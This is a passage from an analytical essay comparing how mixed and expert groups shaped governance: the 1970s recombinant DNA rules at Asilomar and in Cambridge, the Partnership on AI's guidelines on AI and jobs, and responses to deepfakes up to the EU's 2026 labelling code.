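| Technical | Physical barriers; weakened hosts and vectors; chemical treatment of DNA before disposal | Tests of host strains for purity and of new organisms for antibiotic resistance; premises free of rodents and insects |
| Social | Voluntary deferral of some experiments; training; warning staff of hazards; health checks; sharing safer organisms; regular reassessment | A manual of procedures; seats for technicians and an outside resident on each institution's safety committee |
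| Governmental | None | NIH guidelines binding on every laboratory in the city; a city committee to review projects and visit laboratories; a way for staff to report violations to it; reports of unusual illnesses to the health commissioner; fines of $200 a day and closure; a ban on the most hazardous work |

By this count, Cambridge added ten measures: two technical, two social and six governmental. Dividing the measures more finely would raise the total, but more than half would still be governmental. The count leaves out rules that only tightened parts of the Asilomar statement. The most important of these required all P3 experiments to use an especially weak type of host and vector, which NIH graded EK2. Asilomar had already called for weakened organisms in moderate-risk work.

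The ordinance was also a better guide to who should do what. It gave separate tasks to laboratories, their institutions' safety committees, the city committee and the health commissioner, and it let the commissioner close a laboratory that broke the rules. The city drew on the board's work and on a report by the acting health commissioner, and councillors considered 17 amendments. The ten measures therefore came from the whole Cambridge process, not the board alone.

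### Did membership make the difference?

The scientists had given more thought to government oversight than the empty cell in the table suggests. Berg's committee had asked for federal guidelines in 1974, before either group met, and the organisers of Asilomar drafted a scheme for monitoring compliance. They left it out of the final statement because participants had not discussed it and because it mainly suited American institutions. So the residents did not find governmental measures simply because they were not scientists, since a conference with delegates from many countries was also a poor place to design oversight.

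The scientists at Asilomar could urge their colleagues to follow their proposals, while the Cambridge board was advising a city that could fine people, so the board had more reason to suggest a fine. The board also had only one city to consider, whereas the scientists at Asilomar were trying to cover a whole field of research in less than four days.

The board's third advantage was that it began work later, after NIH had published its guidelines. Hayes told Dalton that the extra restrictions came from the reports of other groups. The board selected even its best-known technical requirement, the EK2 rule, from a University of Michigan study, and scientists had to invent weakened bacteria before anyone could require them.

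NIH's advisory committee offers a slightly fairer comparison with Cambridge's board than Asilomar does, because it advised an agency that could attach conditions to public money. Its members were mostly biomedical researchers. Their guidelines required each institution to have a biohazards committee, but according to the National Library of Medicine, Cambridge went further by giving laboratory technicians a place on these committees and requiring safety training for workers. This is some evidence that membership mattered, though a national funder and a city health authority would probably have written different rules whoever advised them.

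People outside both groups may also have helped bring about the technicians' seats. Scheffler reports that in spring 1976 the MIT chapter of Science for the People surveyed 150 technicians, graduate students and others about laboratory safety. It drew attention to poor training, the lack of occupational health services and the need for a system to enforce safety practices. The ordinance addressed all three, at least in part. Krimsky had links to the group and could have brought its concerns to the board, but the resemblance does not prove that he did. If he did, the useful knowledge came from laboratory workers, none of whom sat on the board.

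The board said in its report that its broad membership had kept its deliberations free of the worry that the universities would lose money or researchers if the city banned the work. This is plausible, since a panel of Harvard and MIT biologists would have found it hard to ignore that worry. But it is the board's own account of its impartiality, and it bears more on how strict the rules were than on how many kinds of solution the members could see.

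The board's membership differed from Asilomar's, but this had no visible effect on how it handled the largest questions. The board called the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering "beyond the scope of our charge", and so left out much of what Weiner criticised Asilomar for leaving out. Sullivan had asked about public health, and the board answered that question. At both Asilomar and the board, members mostly accepted the limits set by the convener's question.

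### Judging the two by what followed

There is a good case for having started with the scientists. They went from a public warning to interim federal rules in about seven months, and nobody else could have designed the biological containment that those rules relied on. Cambridge Day reports no known public health crisis linked to recombination research anywhere, including in Cambridge. This supports the scientists' judgement that most of the work could proceed, but it doesn't show how much the safeguards contributed, because the dangers may have been small to begin with.

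David Baltimore, an MIT virologist and one of Asilomar's organisers, complained to his provost that the ordinance's extra rules forbade research that was "legal by NIH" standards. Some Harvard biologists had to look for bench space elsewhere while they waited for their own laboratory. Melvin Chalfen, the city's health commissioner, was unsympathetic. He thought that if safe enough organisms did not exist, the rules gave scientists a reason to create them.

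Asilomar did less to settle the matter with the public. Fredrickson, who is generally sympathetic to the scientists, describes half a decade of recriminations afterward. The government later added several non-scientists to NIH's advisory committee. According to the National Library of Medicine, Berg and other scientists protested because they feared laypeople would not understand the issues.

Cambridge's approach proved most useful for regulating biotechnology companies, a problem that Asilomar had only mentioned. When the companies arrived around 1980, the federal guidelines did not bind them, but a city ordinance could. Biogen, one of the first, worked with the city on a revised ordinance, which passed in 1981 and included a separate process for large-scale production. Scheffler found that the company preferred strict but settled rules to the uncertainty in neighbouring towns. Today 130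 biotech companies hold permits in Cambridge, and the City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Technology* (2022) still ties all recombinant DNA work to NIH's guidelines.

The governmental measures were fragile at first, though. By spring 1979 the city's biohazards committee had lost so many members that it could no longer enforce the rules, and a 1978 ordinance had accidentally repealed them. The city apparently learned of the repeal from Biogen's letter of inquiry.

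### Asilomar again, February 2025

Fifty years after the original conference, Rice University, Stanford University and the Science History Institute organised "The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology" at the same site. More than 300 people attended. The Science History Institute's *2025 Gordon Cain Conference* describes them as a broader group than in 1975, with expertise in many fields. Artists also contributed. The organisers brought in 60 "next-generation leaders" as well, according to Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*. A participant writing for ISAAA AfriCenter was one of only a few Africans there.

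Despite the broader list, Inf'OGM (2025), a French site that follows genetically modified organisms, called the new Asilomar conference a closed-door event for selected participants, as in 1975. GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025) reports an open statement in which civil society groups, scientists and academics challenged the democratic legitimacy of any proposals from the conference.

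The agenda had five themes: research on pathogens and biological weapons, the combination of AI and biotechnology, synthetic cells, the use of biotechnologies outside conventional containment, and how to frame biotechnology's future. It included weapons and wider social questions, which the 1975 organisers had kept off their programme. Participants drafted a collection of "entreaties" on biotechnology governance instead of voting on a single statement. According to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*, each entreaty needed endorsements from at least 10% of attendees.

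## AI and jobs: the Partnership on AI's committee

The Partnership on AI's committee on AI and jobs was deliberately mixed, unlike the scientists at Asilomar or the residents of Cambridge. In 2023, Klinova and Bell drew on the committee's work to argue that deliberately mixed groups find a broader range of solutions.

Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Google's AI company DeepMind founded the Partnership in September 2016. Writing for DeepMind in *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society*, Suleyman (2016) argued that AI's potential would depend on public engagement and ethical discussion as well as on algorithms and data. Fortune (2016) reported that each of the five big companies would have a seat on a ten-member board, and that the Partnership did not intend to lobby governments.

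Its membership has since become much broader. The Partnership on AI's report on its work in 2025 lists more than 100 partners, including the American Civil Liberties Union, the BBC, UNICEF and OpenAI. Companies provided 53% of its revenue and philanthropy the other 47%. Access Now, a digital rights organisation and civil society member, resigned in October 2020.

The Partnership set up its AI and Shared Prosperity Initiative to work out how to steer AI so that more people, wherever they live and whatever their education, can get good jobs. The Ford Foundation funded the project.

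### The committee and its nine sessions

The Partnership on AI's *Redesigning AI for Shared Prosperity* (2021), known as the Agenda, names 24 steering committee members. The table sorts them by the jobs listed beside their names.

| Sector | Members | Where they worked |
|---|---|---|
| Technology companies | 6 | DeepMind, Fin Analytics, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Other companies | 2 | Mastercard, McKinsey |
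| Unions and worker organisations | 4 | AFL-CIO, Self Employed Women's Association, United for Respect (two members) |
| Other civil society | 6 | Bantucracy, Business for Social Responsibility, Data & Society, Joint Center for Political and Economic Studies, PolicyLink, Wadhwani Institute for AI |
| Universities and research projects | 4 | AI Index, MIT, Strathmore University, University of Virginia |
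| Government and international organisations | 2 | US Department of Labor, United Nations |

Some of these placements are debatable. Jack Clark of the AI Index, for example, had previously been OpenAI's policy director. But on any reasonable count this was a multistakeholder body, with about a third of its members from business and a sixth from workers' organisations. Government was poorly represented, with only one member working for a national government and none from a finance ministry or a legislature, although taxes became one of the group's main subjects. None of the 24 members was listed as a frontline worker, though two people from United for Respect, which organises retail workers in the United States, joined the discussions as guest experts.

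The committee met nine times between September 2020 and April 2021 to debate arguments and evidence. A research group of five wrote the Agenda under the committee's guidance. Two of the five, Klinova and Bell, worked for the Partnership, and the others were at OpenAI, Oxford and Harvard. Anton Korinek, an economist on the committee, also helped draft it. The published text records no votes or dissents and does not attribute proposals to particular members, so it is hard to tell which ideas came from the meetings and which the drafters already had.

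### What each actor can do about jobs

Half of the Agenda is an actor map. This is a condensed version:

| Actor | What it can do | What holds it back |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | Explain what would improve or harm their work; bargain through unions, works councils or board seats | They often hear about a system only after managers have bought it, and they may fear losing their jobs if they object |
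| AI developers | Choose which tasks to build for; restrict harmful uses through design, licences or refusing a sale | Tools that assist people are harder to build than tools that replace them, and investors favour companies that need few staff |
| Firms that deploy AI | Choose what to buy; set the targets, hours and pay that go with it | They mostly choose from what developers offer, and feel pressure to cut costs |
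| Investors | Give companies money, contacts and advice | Early investors need high returns, and technology companies spend far more on their own AI research than investors put into AI start-ups |
| Governments | Fund research, buy AI, change taxes, enforce labour law, support people between jobs | Poorer countries have little influence over AI that companies develop elsewhere |
| International bodies | Broker agreements; apply human rights standards | In 2021 there was no binding treaty on AI |

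The right-hand column makes this more useful than the lists of roles that the Working Group on Internet Governance drew up, because it helps explain why an actor that could act does not. The Agenda also describes how these constraints combine. Managers, not frontline staff, decide which AI products to buy, and developers treat those purchases as evidence of demand. But if most products on sale automate jobs, buying one does not show that a manager prefers automation. Workers who know which parts of the job need help have no way to tell the developer, which is often a separate company in another country.

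The drafters did not assume that giving workers a say would slow technology down. They cite research on Germany, where the elected works councils that represent employees appeared to encourage the use of digital technology in workplaces with physically demanding jobs. The map also separates AI researchers from the companies that employ them. Researchers are scarce enough to choose their employer and influence what it builds, but their managers can overrule them, and few researchers know how to assess a product's economic effects.

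### The proposed targets

The Agenda's main proposal was a set of "shared prosperity targets", commitments by AI companies to create good jobs and not destroy them. The drafters modelled these on corporate targets for carbon emissions. They wanted a public definition of success, progress that outsiders could verify, and measures of the number, pay and quality of jobs.

One candidate measure is labour's share of the value a company adds, where value added is roughly the company's sales minus what it buys from other firms:

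labour's share = wages ÷ value added

Suppose a company adds $100 million of value and pays $60 million in wages, so labour's share is 60%. After it installs an AI system, value added rises to $120 million and wages to $66 million. Its workers earn 10% more in total, but their share falls to 55% because the owners of the company and its equipment gained proportionately more. The Agenda calls for examining both total wages and labour's share, broken down by type of worker so that high executive pay does not hide losses among lower-paid workers.

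A company could still make its figures look better by outsourcing its worst-paid work, such as labelling training data, so the drafters wanted the targets to cover suppliers. They also wanted the targets to cover customers, because an AI company may affect far more jobs through what it sells than as an employer. A new service from an online retailer might also eliminate jobs in shops that neither buy from it nor sell to it. The drafters compared tracing such effects to counting a company's indirect carbon emissions, and left open where the company's responsibility for jobs should end.

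The Agenda also left open which measures to use and who should check them. The targets were therefore a well-developed research question in 2021, but there was no commitment for companies to sign. The Agenda allowed for companies to adopt the targets voluntarily, which would make them a social solution, or for a law to require them, which would make them a governmental one.

### Levers beyond the product

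In *Governing AI to Advance Shared Prosperity*, a handbook chapter that grew out of the initiative, Klinova asks why so much AI research aims to replace human labour. The chapter applies Lessig's four constraints (law, markets, norms and architecture) to the people who develop and fund AI.

Law and markets work together here, because many policies that never mention AI change how profitable it is to automate a job. Tax is the clearest example. Klinova cites research by Daron Acemoglu and two other economists, who found that in the 2010s the United States taxed labour too heavily and capital too lightly, which led to too much automation. In a made-up example, a worker costs $50,000 a year plus 25% in tax, and a machine that does the same job costs $55,000 plus 5%. The machine costs more before tax, but after tax it costs $57,750 and the worker costs $62,500, so the employer saves money by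 choosing the less efficient option.

Low interest rates also encourage automation by making it cheaper to invest in machines and software. Limits on migration encourage it too. Klinova gives the example of American lorry driving, where the industry projected a shortage of 160,000 drivers by 2028. The country could admit that many drivers from abroad, or it could develop self-driving lorries that might displace all 3.6 million people who do the job. Klinova accepts that safer roads might still make the technology worthwhile, but argues that the same incentives also produce machines with far fewer benefits.

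The other two constraints come from within the AI field. Lessig argues that norms influence only people who are aware of them, while architecture affects everyone. Klinova counts the field's narrow social make-up as architecture, because it affects which problems researchers notice even if they don't realise it. The field's norms include its ideas of what counts as success. In 2021 researchers competed on tests such as SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks. The best AI system scored 90.4, against a human baseline of 89.8. Klinova argues that such contests reward researchers for matching abilities that billions of people use to earn a living.

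The chapter proposes government prizes for AI that makes workers more productive. It bases them on the driverless vehicle competition that DARPA, the US military's research agency, first held in 2004. Private investors put tens of billions of dollars into autonomous driving over the following decade or so.

These levers involve actors that a product team would have little reason to consult, such as tax authorities, central banks and immigration ministries. Identifying them may not have required a mixed committee, since an AI company could have reached much the same list by hiring an economist. The chapter has one author, although Acemoglu and Korinek, both committee members, commented on drafts. Its argument about tax comes from an economics paper published in 2020.

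Technology leaders consider government solutions as well as technical ones. Klinova cites a survey of 600 founders and executives of American technology companies, in which 62.1% wanted the government to redistribute wealth but not to regulate business. They mostly opposed measures that gave the state or workers more control over products and workplaces. In this area, a group that included unions and labour researchers was likely to produce a different list of solutions.

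### Asking workers

The Agenda had called for more research with workers themselves, and Bell (2022) took this up in *AI and Job Quality*, a qualitative study. Indian call-centre agents, American warehouse workers and data annotators from sub-Saharan Africa kept journals and gave interviews, as Bell describes in the blog post *Drawing From Worker Insights to Chart a Better Path for Workplace AI*. The annotators prepare training data for AI systems, so the study included people who help build AI as well as people who work alongside it.

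Bell found that executives' and managers' decisions shaped whether AI helped or harmed workers. Participants appreciated some uses of AI. The harms they described mostly repeated or intensified those of earlier technologies, which suggests that existing labour protections may be a better starting point than they first appear.

One of the most practical findings is that workers often welcomed AI that helped them with the core tasks of their job, such as a coaching tool, or that took over non-core ones. For a call-centre agent, solving a customer's problem might be core and filing the notes non-core. "Automate the boring parts" is therefore reasonable advice only if the developer knows which parts those are, and the people doing the job are the obvious ones to ask.

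Journals and interviews are good for discovering effects that outsiders miss, but they cannot show how common those effects are. Later survey data also support consulting workers. Tech Brew's *Workers who have less say in AI adoption report lower job satisfaction* (2025) reports that employees with no say in how their workplace uses AI are less satisfied with their jobs. This correlation does not show that consultation raises satisfaction, because employers who consult their staff may also treat them well in other ways.

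### The 2023 Guidelines

In June 2023 the initiative published its main practical result, the Partnership on AI's *Guidelines for AI and Shared Prosperity*. Klinova, Bell and their colleague Sonam Jindal developed them under the committee's guidance.

| Part | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Signals of opportunity | 10 | The system creates new paid tasks; affected workers helped develop it |
| Signals of risk | 18 | It removes a job's core tasks; it predicts the lowest wage a worker will accept |
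| Practices for organisations that create AI | 15 | Assess effects on jobs together with affected workers; build in a way for humans to overrule the system |
| Practices for organisations that use AI | 17 | Stay neutral when workers organise; share productivity gains with them |
| Suggested uses for policymakers | 2 | Build the assessment into standards and regulation; carry it out when weighing new rules or tax breaks |
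| Suggested uses for workers and their organisations | 4 | Audit a system; draft terms for a collective agreement |

To assess an AI system, a user goes through all 28 signals and marks each one as present unless its likelihood is zero. The user then works out which groups would gain or lose and repeats the exercise for suppliers and customers. Opportunities do not cancel out risks, so a tool that raises managers' job satisfaction but also increases warehouse injuries still needs a plan to deal with the injuries.

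The Guidelines are useful for making a company look at effects it would rather ignore, but they work poorly for comparing products. Almost any workplace system could reduce workers' autonomy or satisfaction, so most assessments will list many risks. The Guidelines give a few thresholds, such as treating the loss of more than 10% of a job's tasks, weighted by importance, as significant. They give no overall score, and two companies could assess the same tool honestly and make opposite decisions about it.

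The footnotes offer some evidence of where the ideas came from. Five of the 28 signals cite Bell's study, including the warning about software that reprimands people for time away from their desks, even during breaks. Another cites an interview with Reema Nanavaty, a committee member who directs the Self Employed Women's Association in India, on how AI might leave artisans and garment workers with less room for creativity. A group of engineers could easily have missed both points. The Partnership obtained them through research and an interview, and the workers in Bell's study had no seats on the committee. People can add to a group's knowledge without belonging to it, much as technicians' complaints in Cambridge may have reached the board through an activist group.

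### One risk, four groups

The thirteenth risk signal is detailed monitoring of workers, which means tracking anything beyond the pace and quality of their work. Examples include a person's movements around a warehouse or messages to colleagues. Such monitoring can cause stress, invade privacy and discourage people from forming a union, although it may also improve safety. The Guidelines give each group something to do about it:

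- **Organisations that create AI** should design systems to collect only necessary data, explain what they collect and why, and let workers opt out. Workers should also be able to correct or delete what the system infers about them.
- **Organisations that use AI** should tell workers about each new use of their data and ask for consent.
- **Policymakers** can include the assessment, and with it the question about monitoring, in regulation, or adapt existing worker protection laws.
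- **Workers and unions** can audit a monitoring system, negotiate over data collection and consent, and teach members what to look out for.

The measures depend on each other. Only the developer can build an opt-out button, but the button does little for a warehouse worker whose manager punishes people for pressing it. The Guidelines acknowledge that employers' power makes it hard for workers to consent freely. A collective agreement could forbid the punishment in unionized workplaces, and a law could forbid it elsewhere. This is probably the best example in the initiative's work of several actors making a technical fix more effective.

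The governmental part is by far the weakest, since the Guidelines do not propose any particular limit on monitoring. The 2021 Agenda was more specific. It noted that the United States lacked strong privacy laws for workers. It also pointed to a California law that lets people appoint an agent to exercise their data rights, which might allow "data unions" to bargain for many workers at once.

The 2021 Agenda also discussed taxes on capital, unemployment insurance, retraining, migration and an international digital tax. The 2023 Guidelines dropped these measures, and their section for policymakers is mostly about ways to use the assessment. One reason is that the Guidelines are a tool for judging individual AI systems, and an employer deciding whether to buy scheduling software cannot change the tax code. The committee had also changed, and by June 2023 none of its 23 listed members held a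 post in a government or an international organisation. This may partly explain why it gave governments little advice.

### What the committee left out

The Guidelines explicitly leave out redistribution, such as a universal basic income, which would pay everyone a regular sum whether or not they work. The earlier Agenda gave two reasons for not relying on redistribution alone. Governments can redistribute money within a country far more easily than between countries, so workers in poorer countries might lose their jobs to AI and receive nothing. Concentrated wealth also gives the very rich political power that they could use to resist paying.

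These are good reasons to protect jobs as well as redistribute income, but weaker reasons to leave redistribution off a list of options, especially since AI may eliminate jobs however carefully companies assess it. The Agenda itself had discussed basic income as one way for governments to support displaced workers. In 2023, committee member Andrew Kortina, a co-founder of the payments company Venmo, said in his statement among the endorsements that he hoped policymakers were looking at ways to redistribute corporate profits to workers who lose their jobs.

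The initiative's range of solutions went beyond the technology founders' to include union rights, worker participation and disclosure. But in the end it left out the governmental solution that most of the surveyed founders already supported.

### Endorsement and use

The Guidelines carry 13 endorsements, 12 from individual committee members and one from United for Respect, which had people on the committee. Members who worked at OpenAI and Intel gave statements, but no AI company endorsed the document as an organisation. United for Respect said it hoped to use the Guidelines with workers to evaluate employers.

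The Guidelines are voluntary, which may help explain how such a mixed group could agree on fairly demanding advice. They ask employers to remain neutral when workers organise, although an overwhelming majority of technology founders and executives in the survey that Klinova cites wanted unions to become weaker. Company employees in the group could support that wording without committing their employers to anything. Members would have found it harder to agree on a binding text.

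The Agenda states that no known organisation had turned its promises about shared prosperity into verifiable targets. In 2023 Bell was still leading the design of corporate targets and commitments, according to her speaker profile on an OECD events site. There is no public sign that any company has since adopted the targets, and the Partnership on AI's report on 2025 mentions neither them nor the Guidelines.

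In 2025 the Partnership published *Workers Participating in Transparency*, which concludes that efforts to make AI more transparent largely omit its effects on workers. It recommends that these efforts cover workers, inform them and involve them. The Guidelines had recommended two years earlier that companies disclose severe effects on the labour market, and the finding suggests that few did.

AI companies have put more effort into measuring these effects than into making commitments about them. Anthropic launched its Economic Index in February 2025 to track the kinds of work people use its Claude models for. In September 2025 OpenAI released GDPval, a test that compares AI systems' output with that of professionals in 44 occupations. Both can help governments and unions see which jobs may change, but neither obliges a company to protect those jobs. Klinova thought that scoring AI against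 human workers, as GDPval does, would steer researchers towards replacing people.

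## Deepfakes: from detection tools to shared duties

The Partnership on AI's work on deepfakes has come much closer to law than its work on jobs. A deepfake is an AI-generated or AI-altered image, recording or video that falsely appears authentic. In 2020 a prominent response was a contest to build software to detect them. By August 2026 the European Union required companies that offer generative AI tools to mark their output, and organisations that use the tools to make deepfakes to label the results.

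### The 2020 contest

Facebook funded the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a contest with $1 million in prizes. Entrants used videos that Facebook had filmed and altered to build detectors, programs that look for traces of AI manipulation in a file. Nine experts, from computer-vision researchers to specialists in misinformation trends, advised on how to run the contest. *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma* (Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya, 2021) describes two problems the advisers raised that a better detector would not solve: journalists, fact-checkers and civil society needed access to detectors, and people who make deceptive media would adapt to the detectors in use.

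The results gave little reason to rely on detectors alone. The entrant that ranked first on Facebook's own videos classified about 83% of them correctly, but only about 57% of videos from real users, where it fell to 905th. The best entrant on users' videos classified about 65% correctly, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Deepfakes are also rare among the videos people post. Suppose a platform checks a million videos, 100 of them deepfakes, with a detector that is right 65% of the time on real and fake videos alike. The detector would flag 65 deepfakes and about 350,000 genuine videos, so almost all the flagged videos would be genuine.

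Detectors and generators have both improved since then. Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues (2026), in *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media*, still describe an arms race between the two, and recommend combining detection with policy and records of where media came from.

### Ten people and a dilemma

The advisers' two concerns pull against each other. If more people can use a detector, more journalists can check a suspicious video, but it also becomes easier for someone to learn how to get past it. Claire Leibowicz of the Partnership on AI and two co-authors from other organisations called this the detection dilemma and consulted ten people about it:

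- three who worked in research and development at global media organisations
- three from large technology companies, one in product management and two in AI and content policy
- two machine-learning researchers
- two experts in human rights and the global threats of synthetic media

The group of ten had three one-hour workshops, or at most 30 person-hours of discussion, and then three weeks to review the initial ideas. The group was mixed, but it included no government officials, and the paper lists no one who took part because they had been targeted by a deepfake.

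The resulting map starts with the people who use detectors. It keeps the paper's order, from the setting where a detector is easiest to keep private to the one where it is most exposed.

| Setting | Who uses the detector | How |
|---|---|---|
| Media that could alter millions of lives | Leading forensic experts | Detailed examination, sometimes with custom tools |
| Suspected disinformation, abuse or crime | Journalists, open-source investigators, police | Close human examination with standard tools |
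| Investigations of whole campaigns | Disinformation researchers, platforms' threat analysts | Software checks many items and people review the results |
| Content that users have flagged | Platforms and their users | Automated checks of the flagged items |
| Everything on a platform | Platforms | Automated checks of all content |
| Public use | Ordinary people, non-specialist journalists | Simple tools that give a verdict |

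The other half of the map sorts people who make synthetic media into three levels by their technical resources. People at the top level can do original research and build complex systems from scratch. The middle level build their own tools from other people's research, and the bottom level rely on ready-made apps and websites. A parallel scale ranks how well people can avoid detection.

Six invented characters, or personas, connect these levels to motives:

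- Nation-state Nancy runs technology for a secret military intelligence organisation and can call on top researchers.
- Market-manipulator Mike has similar skills and works for an irresponsible hedge fund or a criminal group.
- Researcher Roberta publishes weaknesses in detectors because she believes openness makes systems stronger.
- Open Ophelia, a student, wants to add Roberta's code to free video software so that she can make funny clips.
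- Propagandist Paul uses consumer apps to make emotive political content for profit.
- Bully Bob, a teenager, uses them to make it look as if schoolmates said terrible things.

The links between the characters are the most useful part. Roberta and Ophelia mean no harm, but Ophelia's software draws on Roberta's research, and Paul and Bob can use that software. A list of villains would have left out Roberta and Ophelia, through whom advanced methods reach everyone else. It would also have left out the places to intervene, which are the norms for publishing research and the design of popular apps.

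### Levers besides the detector

Leibowicz and colleagues recommended a middle course between sharing detectors too widely and sharing them too little. A small number of trusted organisations would hold the strongest detectors. Civil society hubs would vet journalists and others in their networks and give them access to weaker versions, along with funding and training. This answers the request from the contest's advisers, but it gives the hubs a good deal of power. The paper acknowledges that newsrooms in poorer countries could be left with little access, and leaves open who should decide who gets it.

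Two of the levers lie outside detection research. First, app stores could require tools that generate media to add a hidden signature to their output, which is much easier to find than an accidental trace. This would stop Bob and Paul, who depend on consumer apps, but not Nancy. The other lever is training for people who use forensic tools, because an untrained reporter may misread a detector's result. The signature is a technical fix, while the app store rule and the training are social solutions.

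Leibowicz and colleagues devote one sentence to regulation. They inferred from governments' attempts to limit the spread of strong encryption software that a law on how to share detectors was unlikely to succeed. This doubt is reasonable, but it concerns one narrow kind of law, and the study considered no others. In April 2021 the European Commission proposed a law that would make people disclose deepfakes. An official in the workshops might have raised that option, but the organisers had asked about detectors, which probably limited the answers as much as their choice of participants did.

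It is also unclear how much the workshops added. The paper cites a 2020 article by Aviv Ovadya, one of its authors, for the app-store idea, and the contest's advisers had already asked for wider access. The paper does not record which ideas came from the ten. It shows that a mixed group could produce a useful map in a few hours, but its authors might have done as well alone.

### Builders, creators and distributors

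Two years later, the Partnership on AI shifted its focus from detection tools to the whole path synthetic media takes to its audience. Its *Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media* (2023) divides 20 recommended practices by role. More than 100 contributors gave feedback over a year. The framework concentrates on realistic images, audio and video, not text.

| Role | Practices | Examples |
|---|---|---|
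| All three roles | 3 | Work together on research, media literacy and policy proposals |
| Builders of the technology | 6 | Explain its risks; build in hidden marks; publish rules for its use |
| Creators of synthetic media | 2 | Explain how they obtained consent from the people shown; disclose synthetic elements |
| Distributors and publishers | 9 | Label synthetic content they confidently detect; correct mistakes promptly; label, demote or remove harmful content |

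An organisation can have more than one role. For example, a social media platform that offers an AI image tool is both a builder and a distributor. The framework also distinguishes direct disclosure, which the audience can see or hear, from indirect disclosure, which is embedded in the file for software to read.

The roles depend on one another. Suppose a campaign volunteer makes a synthetic video of a candidate. If the builder's tool adds a hidden mark, a platform can read it and show viewers a label even if the volunteer says nothing. If the platform strips the mark when it compresses the video, the builder's work is wasted. Dividing the duties by role reveals this dependence, which a detector made by any one of these actors would not.

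The Partnership on AI's *Industry Leaders Launch Framework for Responsible Use of AI-Generated Media* names ten launch partners: Adobe, the BBC, Bumble, CBC/Radio-Canada, D-ID, OpenAI, Respeecher, Synthesia, TikTok and WITNESS, a human rights organisation that works with video. Google, Meta and Microsoft joined later. Supporters agreed to take part in a community of practice and to write up a case each year. The Partnership said it would not audit or certify them, so a company could ignore a practice without penalty. Governments had no role of their own in the framework.

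### What 18 organisations reported

The Partnership on AI's *From Principles to Practices* (2024) drew lessons from the first 11 cases. More cases followed, and 18 supporting organisations had contributed by June 2025. Because these organisations wrote about their own conduct, the cases are better evidence of the difficulties they faced than of how well they followed the framework.

Labelling turned out to be harder than the framework suggested. The Partnership on AI (2024) published five cases, from Meta, Microsoft, the child-protection organisation Thorn, the image-verification company Truepic and Stanford researchers. The cases cover the difference between AI-edited and AI-generated content, and label fatigue, in which audiences grow tired of labels. The same AI label would be accurate on a photograph retouched to remove a speck of dust and on a fabricated picture of a riot, but it would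 do little to help viewers tell them apart.

The Partnership on AI's *How Google's research informed its approach to direct disclosure* reports that a plain "AI or not" label can make it harder for users to judge whether content is trustworthy. Google recommended prominent labels where deceptive content could do serious harm. It also reported that platforms find it harder to identify such content as the volume grows.

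WITNESS contributed an example from film-making. The documentary *Welcome to Chechnya* protected people at risk by giving them other faces, and used a halo effect to show viewers where it had done so. This made the disclosure part of the film, an approach that engineers designing a warning label for a platform might well not have thought of.

In *Safeguarding Trust and Dignity in the Age of AI-Generated Media*, Leibowicz and Cardona (2025) drew 30 recommendations from the cases, under seven themes including media literacy, high-risk content and consent. They assigned these to seven kinds of actor, adding academia, civil society, philanthropy and policymakers to the original three. One recommendation calls on policymakers to consider regulating synthetic media in elections, with strict disclosure requirements. The Partnership on AI also holds that voluntary commitments should complement government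 regulation, not replace it, a clear change from the single sceptical sentence of 2021.

One drawback of the wider map is that actors share some duties so broadly that each can easily leave them to the others. Four of the 30 recommendations are addressed to six of the seven kinds of actor at once, including one for industry-wide thresholds for which edits are important enough to disclose. The recommendations do not name anyone to take the lead.

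### The European code

The European Union's AI Act solves that problem by naming who is responsible. Article 50 requires providers to mark AI-generated content and deployers, who use AI systems in their work, to disclose deepfakes. Deployers must also disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Companies that break these rules face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation.

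The Act left the practical details to a voluntary code. Six independent experts drafted it with input from more than 180 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (10 June 2026). The AI Office, the part of the Commission that helps enforce the Act, convened the participants after issuing a public call. The Commission says they included AI providers, makers of marking and detection tools, associations of deployers, civil society organisations, academics and very large platforms.

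They met in two working groups, one on providers' duties and one on deployers'. According to the European Commission, the first session, on 17 November 2025, covered marking and detection techniques, and a joint session the next day covered how the two sets of duties connect. The final code appeared less than seven months later.

The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out separate commitments for the two groups. It also covers model developers and platforms, but mostly in optional measures.

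| Actor | What signatories must do | What the code only encourages or allows |
|---|---|---|
| Providers | Put signed metadata and a hidden watermark in images, audio and video; offer a detector for their marks | Detect content whose marks someone has removed; bring in outside experts for tests |
| Deployers | Show an "AI" icon or equivalent label by the time people first see a deepfake; correct labelling errors that others report | Train staff; give outsiders a way to report errors |
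| Developers of underlying models | Nothing in this role | Build watermarks into the model |
| Platforms and search engines | Nothing in this role | Preserve metadata; offer labelling tools when users upload content |

Plain text cannot carry metadata, so a watermark is enough. The code exempts texts too short to watermark reliably. Artistic and satirical works need a label that does not spoil them.

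Providers must give media organisations, fact-checkers, researchers and civil society free and unlimited use of their detectors. The advisers to Facebook's contest had asked for such access six years earlier. But these detectors look for marks that providers deliberately add. The drafters did not think detectors that work without marks were mature enough to meet the law's requirements, so the system would miss Nancy's unmarked deepfakes. Bob would not have to label his deepfakes, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use. The company behind his app would still have to mark them.

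Companies in the working groups could not veto the text, because the six experts wrote it, and the European Commission and the AI Board, which represents member states, judged whether it was adequate. A company could refuse to sign, but would then have to show the authorities that its own approach met the law. It could sign either section, though the Commission does not let signatories pick individual commitments.

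### Since August 2026

The rules took effect on 2 August, but systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output (Lewis Silkin, *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light*, 2026). Anthropic signed the code and began marking Claude's output worldwide (Stanciuc, *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide*, 12 August 2026). A dispute followed over whether watermarks make AI writing worse. Experts rejected the claim that they do, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (2026).

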